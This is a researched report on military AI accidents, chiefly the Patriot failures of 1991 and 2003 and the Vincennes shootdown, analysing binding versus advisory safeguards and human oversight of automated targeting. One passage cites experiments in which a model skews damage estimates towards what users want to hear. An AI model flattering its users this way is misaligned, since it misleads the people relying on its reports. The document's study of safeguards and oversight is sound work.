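# Failures of military AI under operational stress, and what they show about built-in and added safeguards

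## Military AI, operational stress and two kinds of safeguard

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to detect, classify, predict, recommend or act in tasks that would otherwise need human judgement. It ranges from the air-defence computers of the 1980s to language models that summarise intelligence reports. Forces using such software have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, missed incoming missiles and sent weapons to the wrong targets. Friendly fire is a mistaken attack by an armed force on its own or allied side.

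Engineers and lawyers who study these accidents often argue about whether safeguards should be built in or bolted on. Designers specify a built-in safeguard along with the system, so the rest of the system depends on it. A bolt-on safeguard is one that someone adds to a finished system through software, procedure, training or contract. The usual claim is that only built-in safeguards keep working when conditions get bad. That claim is hard to test as it stands because it combines two different things.

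### What counts as AI

The oldest kind of military AI is rule-based automation. Engineers write the rules by hand, such as one that classifies an object as a missile if it descends at a certain angle and speed and sends no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, a coded radio signal that identifies an aircraft as friendly. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile battery, and Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system, work largely this way. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe them as expert systems, an earlier form of AI, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that function on.

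Computer vision finds objects in images. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began by using it to spot objects in video (Kreps 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information and proposes targets or actions but leaves approval to a person. By early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for it. Autonomous vehicles steer themselves, as early Tomahawk cruise missiles already did by matching the ground below against stored maps. Language models are the newest of these technologies, and Anthropic's model Claude reportedly runs inside the Maven system (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*).

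A Patriot failure from 1991 is relevant to neural networks in one respect. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts software into five grades by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how much chance anything else has to intervene. The programming technique doesn't affect the grade, so a hand-written classifier that fires on its own gets the same grade as a learned one that does. Older accidents are therefore good evidence about an arrangement that has hardly changed, in which a machine labels an object, a weapon is ready to fire, and a crew has little time to disagree.

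The older cases are poorer evidence about the labelling itself. In a learned system, engineers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes the rule behind a particular answer, so an investigator may have no rule to find after a failure, whereas in a rule-based system they can look for one. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that users find it harder to recognise a wrong output from a learned system, and that one error can compound when several systems feed the same decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, and that developers mostly lack tools to warn the operator when they do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list stranger faults, such as a model skewing its damage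 estimates towards what the user wants to hear, but as far as the memo shows, researchers have seen these only in experiments, not in combat. The older cases probably understate how hard it is to notice an error, but they show well enough what happens after one goes unnoticed.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Militaries divide the cycle in different ways. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the services, describes six phases.

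Commanders first set objectives and priorities. This is still human work; Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider AI support at this stage more an aspiration than a reality. In the second phase, analysts build a file on each candidate target and rank the candidates. Software does the most in this phase. It can correlate phone records with imagery, nominate people or buildings as targets, and rank them.

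This phase includes two checks. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Validation determines whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under *JP 3-60*, vetting is optional. The commander requests it for targets with a high risk of misidentification, on the reasoning that vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. An unfavourable vetting result does not limit the commander's authority to strike. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

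In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to anything nearby, often with software that proposes the munition. The commander decides in the fourth phase, and the attack takes place in the fifth. Autonomous weapons work only in this fifth phase. Once somebody activates them, they can identify, select and strike a target without further human input. The Maven system is also used in this phase to send the target data and the fire order to the artillery after a person approves. In the last phase, analysts use software to judge what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

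Targeting can be deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting is planned in advance. For US air strikes, the planning cycle takes 72 hours, which leaves time for checks but also means that information can become outdated. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during the day, in a quick sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same standards formally apply to both, although according to the Department of Defense manual, staff may know dynamic targets in less detail before a strike.

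Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement covers the fourth phase and the start of the fifth. In a worked example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and damage estimates, picks one and asks for strike options. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already overhead. The new plan has a bigger bomb and a new damage estimate, and an officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh it. At every step, people choose from options that software has composed. Blanchard and Bruun call the resulting risk indirect, since harm follows only if someone accepts false information and acts on it. Human review therefore protects against this risk only to the extent that users can tell the information is false.

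### Operational stress

Operational stress means conditions of real use that strain a system and its crew. It takes several forms:

- Time pressure: in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread ambiguous signals and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.
- Volume: US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to help prioritise them, as Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reported.
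- Broken communications: a drone loses its radio link, and its operator can no longer call off an attack.
- Enemy interference: an adversary sends false signals to a sensor, so that a harmless object resembles a threat.
- Situations outside those tested: an image classifier that learned from European winters has to find tanks in a desert.

These stresses tend to arrive together, and volume deserves more attention than it gets. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven system to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rightly present this as a gain, but it also leaves one person where there used to be a hundred who might have noticed something odd. Those who remain are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Experimenters have studied this bias for decades, and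 the ICRC considers it particularly acute under high pressure. Trials will often miss this problem. Kreps points out that military exercises can overstate a tool's readiness because they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy.

### When a safeguard arrives, and whether it stops anything

"Bolt-on versus built-in" mixes two separate questions about a safeguard: when it was added and how strongly it constrains action. A binding safeguard blocks or changes the action by default, unless someone deliberately overrides it. An advisory safeguard informs or warns, but lets the action go ahead by default. Either kind can be built in from the start or added later.

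In an invented case, a targeting program stores a file on every building, with the date when an analyst last checked what the building was. Some of those dates are years old. Designers or commanders could deal with this in four ways.

| | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | The original display flags any file older than 90 days. The analyst may carry on. | The original design requires a check within the past 90 days. Without one, the planning software cannot produce a strike order. |
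| Bolt-on | After an accident, headquarters adds a pop-up warning, or orders analysts to look at the date. | After an accident, the contractor adds a lock that rejects old files unless an officer overrides it. |

At five targets a day, all four safeguards probably work. At four hundred a day, with the flag showing on half the files, analysts will stop reading it, even if it was in the original specification. A lock added later would still block the file. In this example, whether a safeguard can block a file matters more than when it was added.

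When a lock is added also matters in another way. The late lock covers only the route that the contractor thought of, and a planner in a hurry may type the coordinates into a different program. The early lock is harder to get round because every later step needs the date. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a paper on business software, makes the general claim that people bypass or forget safeguards added afterwards, while one built into the architecture holds as long as the action has to pass through it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for testing. Its condition also concerns where the safeguard sits, and a late addition can sometimes sit in the same place.

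US safety engineers have long ranked protections by effectiveness. MIL-STD-882E ranks designs that remove the hazard first, followed by design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, engineered devices that interrupt it, warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone for hazards that could kill, and they cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of warnings or training. The order follows effectiveness fairly closely, so a warning ranks fourth even if it was part of the original design. The Pentagon reissued the standard in September 2023 with a change covering civilian harm mitigation, according to a 2024 presentation on the site of NDIA, a US defence industry association.

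Real cases repeatedly involve orders that are compulsory in law but advisory in the sense used here. If headquarters forbids strikes based on old target files but nothing checks a file's age, the strike goes ahead whenever somebody forgets the order. Similarly, a no-strike list is binding only if the software or the approving officer must compare every target against it before release. Otherwise, a busy person may not open it.

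Human approval is the other complication, because its strength as a safeguard depends on the system's mode. In manual mode, Patriot waits for the operator to fire, so the operator is a binding safeguard. In automatic mode, it engages the selected target independently, and the same operator has only a chance to object. Even in manual mode, operators provide little protection if they have only the system's own label for the target to rely on.

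### Architecture-level accountability

Some proposals go further than locks on particular errors. One is architecture-level accountability, a design that blocks any consequential action until it has a named decision-maker, the required checks and a record of both. In the invented case, the system would not send the strike order until an officer had signed in, the date check had passed and both had been recorded together.

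Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, come closest to a specification. Data enter with a label for source and reliability. One or more models turn the data into summaries or options, never executable commands. A layer under the state's control routes the work and sends doubtful cases upward, and another applies policy checks and requirements for human review. An authorisation layer then stops any operationally consequential action that rests on model output alone. The last layer logs the model version, the prompts, the rules that were triggered and what people did. Wei and Shu want human authority to come from this structure rather than depend on an operator staying cautious under pressure. Their main worry is that a commercial supplier might change or withdraw its model. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment.

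Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a directive to require something similar: a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement where AI generated the target, and logs that investigators can read. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry its time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. Both proposals are sensible, but a directive on its own is an added safeguard and only advisory. It becomes built-in when an order cannot be sent without the accountable person's name on it. Even then, the name does not improve the intelligence behind the order. An officer who signs four hundred orders in a shift may leave a complete record, but he has no time to make the decisions it contains.

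### Missed threats and false targets

Every safeguard that can stop a wrong strike can also stop a right one. Michael Santoro, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, gives the example of a white van that appears after intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, when soldiers have little other information. Soldiers who fire on weak signals will kill civilians, but if they wait for strong ones, some of the vans will explode. A false positive is a harmless object that the system or crew takes for a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that they miss. With a given sensor, reducing false positives increases false negatives, and vice versa.

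The point where the balance falls follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a threat, *M* the cost of missing a real one and *F* the cost of striking a harmless one. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold drops to one tenth, and nine in ten of the objects that only just meet it are harmless. Somebody has to choose *F* and *M*, or a threshold that implies them, and this design choice settles a good part of the decision before any crew uses the system.

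A system's surroundings matter as much as its values. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects. If half of 1,000 objects are threats, it flags 450 threats and 25 harmless objects. If only ten are threats, it flags nine threats and about 50 harmless objects, so most of its alarms are false even though the classifier is the same. A cut-off for raising the alarm that works well when most objects in the sky are enemy missiles can therefore be badly wrong when most are friendly aircraft.

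Santoro concludes that armies should fix the balance in advance and stop counting on a last-second human override, which is weakest when the stakes are highest. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. His argument is persuasive when the operator has no more information than the system, as in the case he describes, but much less so when the operator can telephone the airfield or look out of the window. The value of an override therefore depends largely on whether the operator has an independent source of information and the time to use it.

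Kreps proposes a middle course of standard confidence bands, with immediate action at high confidence, human review in the middle and more intelligence collection at the low end. NATO members currently apply different thresholds, so two allies can read the same data differently. But the scheme depends on confidence scores, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say are often dubious, and a mistake made with high confidence would lead to immediate action without human review.

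A binding safeguard is easiest to justify where there is a safe state, a condition such as switched off or stopped that a failing system can enter without causing harm. A planned strike on a building usually has one, because the strike can be postponed. A battery with a missile coming at it has no safe state, because holding fire can also cause casualties. A lock that would be sensible for a planned strike could therefore get the battery's crew killed.

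### Five questions for each case

These distinctions come down to five questions that an investigator can put to any accident:

1. Which safeguard existed, including any that the crew had switched off or never connected?
2. When was it added: with the original design, before the system entered service, or after an earlier failure?
3. Was it binding or advisory in the mode that the crew was using that day?
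4. What did operational stress do to it?
5. Would a binding safeguard have prevented the harm, and at what cost?

An inquiry with access to recorded data and witnesses can often settle the first four questions. The fifth concerns something that did not happen, and hindsight makes it look easier to answer than it is. To answer it fairly, the inquiry has to name a particular lock, show that the information the lock needed was available at the time, and count the real threats it would have let through. The lock on old files, for instance, would not stop a file that an analyst checked yesterday and got wrong. A yes to the fifth question also does not prove that the missing lock was the cause, since accident researchers disagree about how much to blame design, complexity and the organisation that ran the system.

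## Official inquiries into the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Kuwait and Iraq made the opposite error and shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. The public record is unusually good because official investigators examined the software in the first case and had wreckage and witnesses in the second. It is still incomplete, because the fullest reports on 2003 remain secret and the batteries recorded little of what their crews saw.

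### The drifting clock at Dhahran

Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to run for a few hours at one site, then move before the enemy found it. In the Gulf War, the Army kept batteries running in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the Scud killed 28 people and wounded 97, and that no Patriot was fired at it.

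A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether software had caused the 1991 failure. GAO's report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced it to the way the computer converted its clock time.

When a Patriot radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes only what the radar detects within a box of airspace at that position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the range gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing there and the battery does not intercept the Scud.

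The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To get seconds, the computer multiplied by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers had room for only 24. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. The error in the time is therefore

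error = running time × 2⁻²⁰.

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, which gives

360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

A Scud travels far in a third of a second. The times and distances below come from the GAO, and the last column extrapolates linearly from Israeli measurements.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
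|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The battery had passed that point about 80 hours before the attack. GAO's distances for the shift imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be nearer 575 metres, but the battery would still have failed to track the Scud.

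Skeel noticed that rounding alone cannot explain the miss. To follow a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock readings are too small by the same one part in a million, subtracting them removes almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by less than two millimetres. According to Skeel, programmers adapting Patriot for Scuds had written a more accurate conversion routine but put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a time with the old error from a time without it, so the full error of a third of a second remained. If he is right, the partial repair made a previously harmless flaw fatal. That would be better evidence against bolt-on changes than anything GAO found, but it rests on a short article that names no source for the partial repair.

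The Army had two weeks' notice of the drift. Israeli crews ran data recorders on their Patriots, while American commanders left theirs unused for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama on 11 February. Officials there assumed that other users ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a stretch, and they never worked out when the error would become disabling, although the calculation is simple. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because air and ground transport took time to arrange.

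That warning was therefore the only safeguard in place on the day. It was an advisory measure added to the system, and it was too vague to act on because it did not define continuous running, the stress that caused the drift. Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a timer that forced a restart every eight hours would have taken the battery out of service for only about 0.3% of the time. The timer would have needed a way to postpone the restart during an attack, and the six batteries around Dhahran would have had to stagger their restarts.

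Such a timer would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but it is less clear whether it would have hit the Scud. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) puts early estimates of Patriot's success against Scuds at 40 to 50% and later ones at 5 to 10%. On the fifth question, the timer would therefore have prevented the failure to track, but only might have prevented the 28 deaths.

### How automatic mode became normal

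Patriot also produced false alarms in 1991. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* recounts how two Patriots were fired at nothing, in what looked at the time like history's first interception of a ballistic missile in combat. The Army was still pleased with the system after the war, and it changed how it used Patriot.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator can only object to a shot. Hawley traces the logic of this mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among other air traffic, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised leaving automatic mode off.

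Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle each step by hand. After 1991 the Army habitually ran Patriot in automatic mode, and over the same years it shortened crews' training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley says he argued against this at the time and described the dangers in a 1992 working paper. The paper went unpublished until 2005, so the evidence for his warning is partly his own account, though he reports that a senior technical specialist on the Army's later investigation thought the paper had predicted everything.

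### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the war with Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was lost while returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that ground crew tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. The navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display.

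In 2003, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles shot down a descending Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The crew's computer could also recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so threaten the battery itself. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet.

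US Central Command, which ran the war, judged that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed IFF. The British board identified more causes, and its finding on communications is probably the most useful. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with that wider picture, even without a working IFF.

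The same isolation may explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board also counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have helped.

The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, and thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how well the system suited its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because ten seconds, unlike a minute, is hardly long enough to question a symbol. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated this specific accident and had access to American witness statements.

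Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, said in The Register that he could not see how the software had confused the subsonic Tornado with an anti-radiation missile. The only such missile in the region, he said, was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound. He also inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had been off, so nobody could be certain that the crew's IFF challenge had been sent properly. The inference is plausible, but it does not overturn the board's main finding, because the lack of any IFF reply throughout the mission suggests that the fault was in the aircraft.

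### The F/A-18

Patriot screens had been showing nonexistent missiles since before the invasion. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, was in its command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report quoted in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines never heard about it. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggested that two similar radars following the same aircraft could create a false missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), which mainly blames how the Pentagon buys software, also describes these "ghost tracks" and connects them with the second shootdown.

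The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that on 24 March, the day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it, but no one was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April that arrangement failed, in roughly this order:

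1. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying south after a bombing mission. An E-3 radar aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot's computers held them as unknown and did not match their own tracks to the E-3's, according to a reconstruction by CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the Navy.
2. A Patriot battery reported one of them to battalion headquarters as an Iraqi missile, and headquarters agreed. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the same "missile" and concluded that it was the target.
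3. Each report made the other operators more confident, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates from Central Command's summary. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the forward battery. Intelligence briefings had told the battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads in this area.
4. An officer at headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, and within seconds two missiles were on their way.
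5. Nobody had opened the display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The accounts differ on two points. Central Command says headquarters ordered the launch, but Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the battery would fire by itself. CNA says Patriot misclassified the aircraft, whereas Hawley wrote in 2017 that radar interference created a false track and the interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, detected the F/A-18. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the second disagreement may never be settled. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, according to Hawley, but Central Command announced in December 2004 that no discipline was warranted.

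Riggs's Army sources also described two near misses. About a hundred miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they checked the flight data, including the speed, and held fire. The next day the forward battery's screen showed fifteen missiles at once while its link to headquarters was down. The crew had authority to fire but chose not to, because they no longer trusted the system. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that human control over air defences has in some situations become effectively meaningless. That was true of the launch that killed White, but these two crews, with the same equipment in the same week, exercised real control.

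After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, began requiring the batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this made Patriot ineffective, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the Board counted eight certain successes and one probable. None of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life. They were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight, but their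 short range and the need to hit possible chemical warheads high up made them harder to intercept. An assessment of any safeguard that would have saved the three airmen has to consider whether it would also have hindered these interceptions.

The Board found three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever fixed it properly. The second was that Patriot, the E-3s and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the connections and software to share and match their tracks, although people assumed they did this, and a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The third was the operating mode, which was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were nine missiles in thirty days, among some 41,000 coalition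 sorties.

The Board's totals can illustrate the effect of this ratio. If Patriot wrongly engages a friendly aircraft on a fraction *e* of sorties, the expected number of such engagements is 41,000 × *e*. This calculation treats every sortie as equally exposed, which is certainly too simple.

| Assumed error rate per sortie | Expected engagements of friendly aircraft | Share of all engagements, with nine real missiles |
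|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

The middle row matches what happened. Patriot did not engage 99.995% of friendly sorties, but two of the eleven engagements by US units were friendly fire. The error rate would have to be twenty times lower to reduce the expected number of friendly aircraft engaged to 0.1. To be 95% confident of such a rate, testers would need about 1.2 million sorties without an error, more than any trial programme flies. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a safeguard of this kind is reliable enough, which is a reason to add a second one that fails for different reasons.

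The crews' screens were much less reliable than the table suggests. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, about 4% of missile symbols were genuine. Patriot fired at only two aircraft, so about 99% of those false tracks were rejected before launch. Riggs's evidence suggests that soldiers' scepticism accounted for much of this.

### What the crews had learned

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the secret inquiry reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They found that the Army taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews became good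 at these routines and mistook this for readiness. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake one kind of target for another. The developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the test results were not included in operator training. Everyone assumed that the crew would catch the mistakes, but no test had checked whether a crew could. The Army board concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

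His remedy is longer and harder training that uses confusing cases. *Machine Failing* doubts that experienced operators would have done much better, given how little time and information they had. That doubt is reasonable in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew was cut off from headquarters, but less so in the F/A-18 case, where one more display would have shown the target's speed.

### What "built-in" would have had to mean

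The first four of the five questions have these answers for the aircraft.

| Safeguard | When someone added it | Binding or advisory | What stress did to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF reply (Tornado) | Original design | Binding: a reply would have prevented the engagement | The transponder was silent and the aircrew did not know |
| Crew's decision to fire (Tornado) | Original design | Binding in form | Little time, no outside information, training to fire early |
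| Launchers on standby (F/A-18) | After the Tornado | Binding until someone lifted it | An order to get ready also released the missiles |
| Friendly report from the E-3 (F/A-18) | Available from another system | Advisory | Patriot's computer never matched it to the track |

Identification friend or foe (IFF) shows that a built-in safeguard can fail under stress. It was part of the Patriot's design, and the rest of the system depended on it. This dependence was dangerous because the computer counted a missing reply as evidence of a hostile target, so a failure of IFF pushed the crew towards firing. A reply could be missing because the target was an enemy, its transponder was dead, a code was wrong or the challenge never arrived, and the crew could not tell which.

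An effective built-in safeguard would have had to report its own failure to the people relying on it. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF but no reason to use it, because they did not know theirs had failed. The safeguard would also have needed a second, independent way to recognise friendly aircraft, and a rule that the lack of an IFF reply alone could never complete a hostile classification. All of this could have been in the original design, and most of it could have been added later. The standby rule shows the risk of adding safeguards later. It did block launches, but its designers let it be lifted by an order that crews already used for something else.

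The British board wanted Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to match the known threat from Iraq, and that information existed before the war. Narrower criteria would probably have spared the Tornado, though Patriot might then have missed a weapon that nobody expected Iraq to have. The change would not have let any of the nine ballistic missiles through.

Whether a lock would have saved the F/A-18 depends on which account is right. If Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself, a lock that compared the target's speed, which the computer already had, with a missile's would have stopped the launch. If the target was a false one created by interference, its apparent speed might have passed that test. In that case, only a lock that used the E-3's report of nearby friendly aircraft could have blocked the shot, and it would have needed the links that the Board found missing.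 Such a lock would also sometimes block fire on a real missile descending near a friendly aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off, and modifying the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would come on for every type of IFF failure. This work was under way by May 2004.

The American changes took longer. The Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software. It also tried out a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it thought two people in a van should no longer run the battle. When these changes were tested in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017 crews were learning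 to question the system's labels, and the Air Force still had to approve every shot. Even so, similar incidents recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script.

Progress on the links between systems has been slower still. Janes watched the Army test a network that joined Patriot radars with those of another type, in a live firing where one interceptor failed to launch as planned. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) describes how a coalition partner's air defences destroyed three US F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. Early reports disagreed about the weapon. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, most observers suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, so the case can't yet count as a fourth Patriot failure. Defense Daily's *What Operation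 Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* reports that each partner in that campaign had its own air picture and none could see the others' in time. The Defense Science Board had reported a similar problem 21 years earlier.

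## Official inquiries into two warship shootdowns

Aegis does at sea much of what Patriot does on land. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computers sort them, and sailors in the ship's combat information centre decide which to fire at. Two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data and destroyed an Iranian airliner. In 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg hit an American fighter while working from incomplete data that they thought was complete.

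### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two reasons the crew had to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark a year earlier, and intelligence pointed to an assault that weekend. Seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles.

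Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His team had sworn testimony from the crew and data tapes from the ship, and the testimony conflicted with the tapes on the most important points.

| | What the tapes recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet at launch | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating |
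| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. To challenge a contact, an operator set a window of distance, and the equipment accepted replies from within it. The operator on duty left the window over Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew out of it, and Fogarty's team thought a military aircraft on the ground there had answered.

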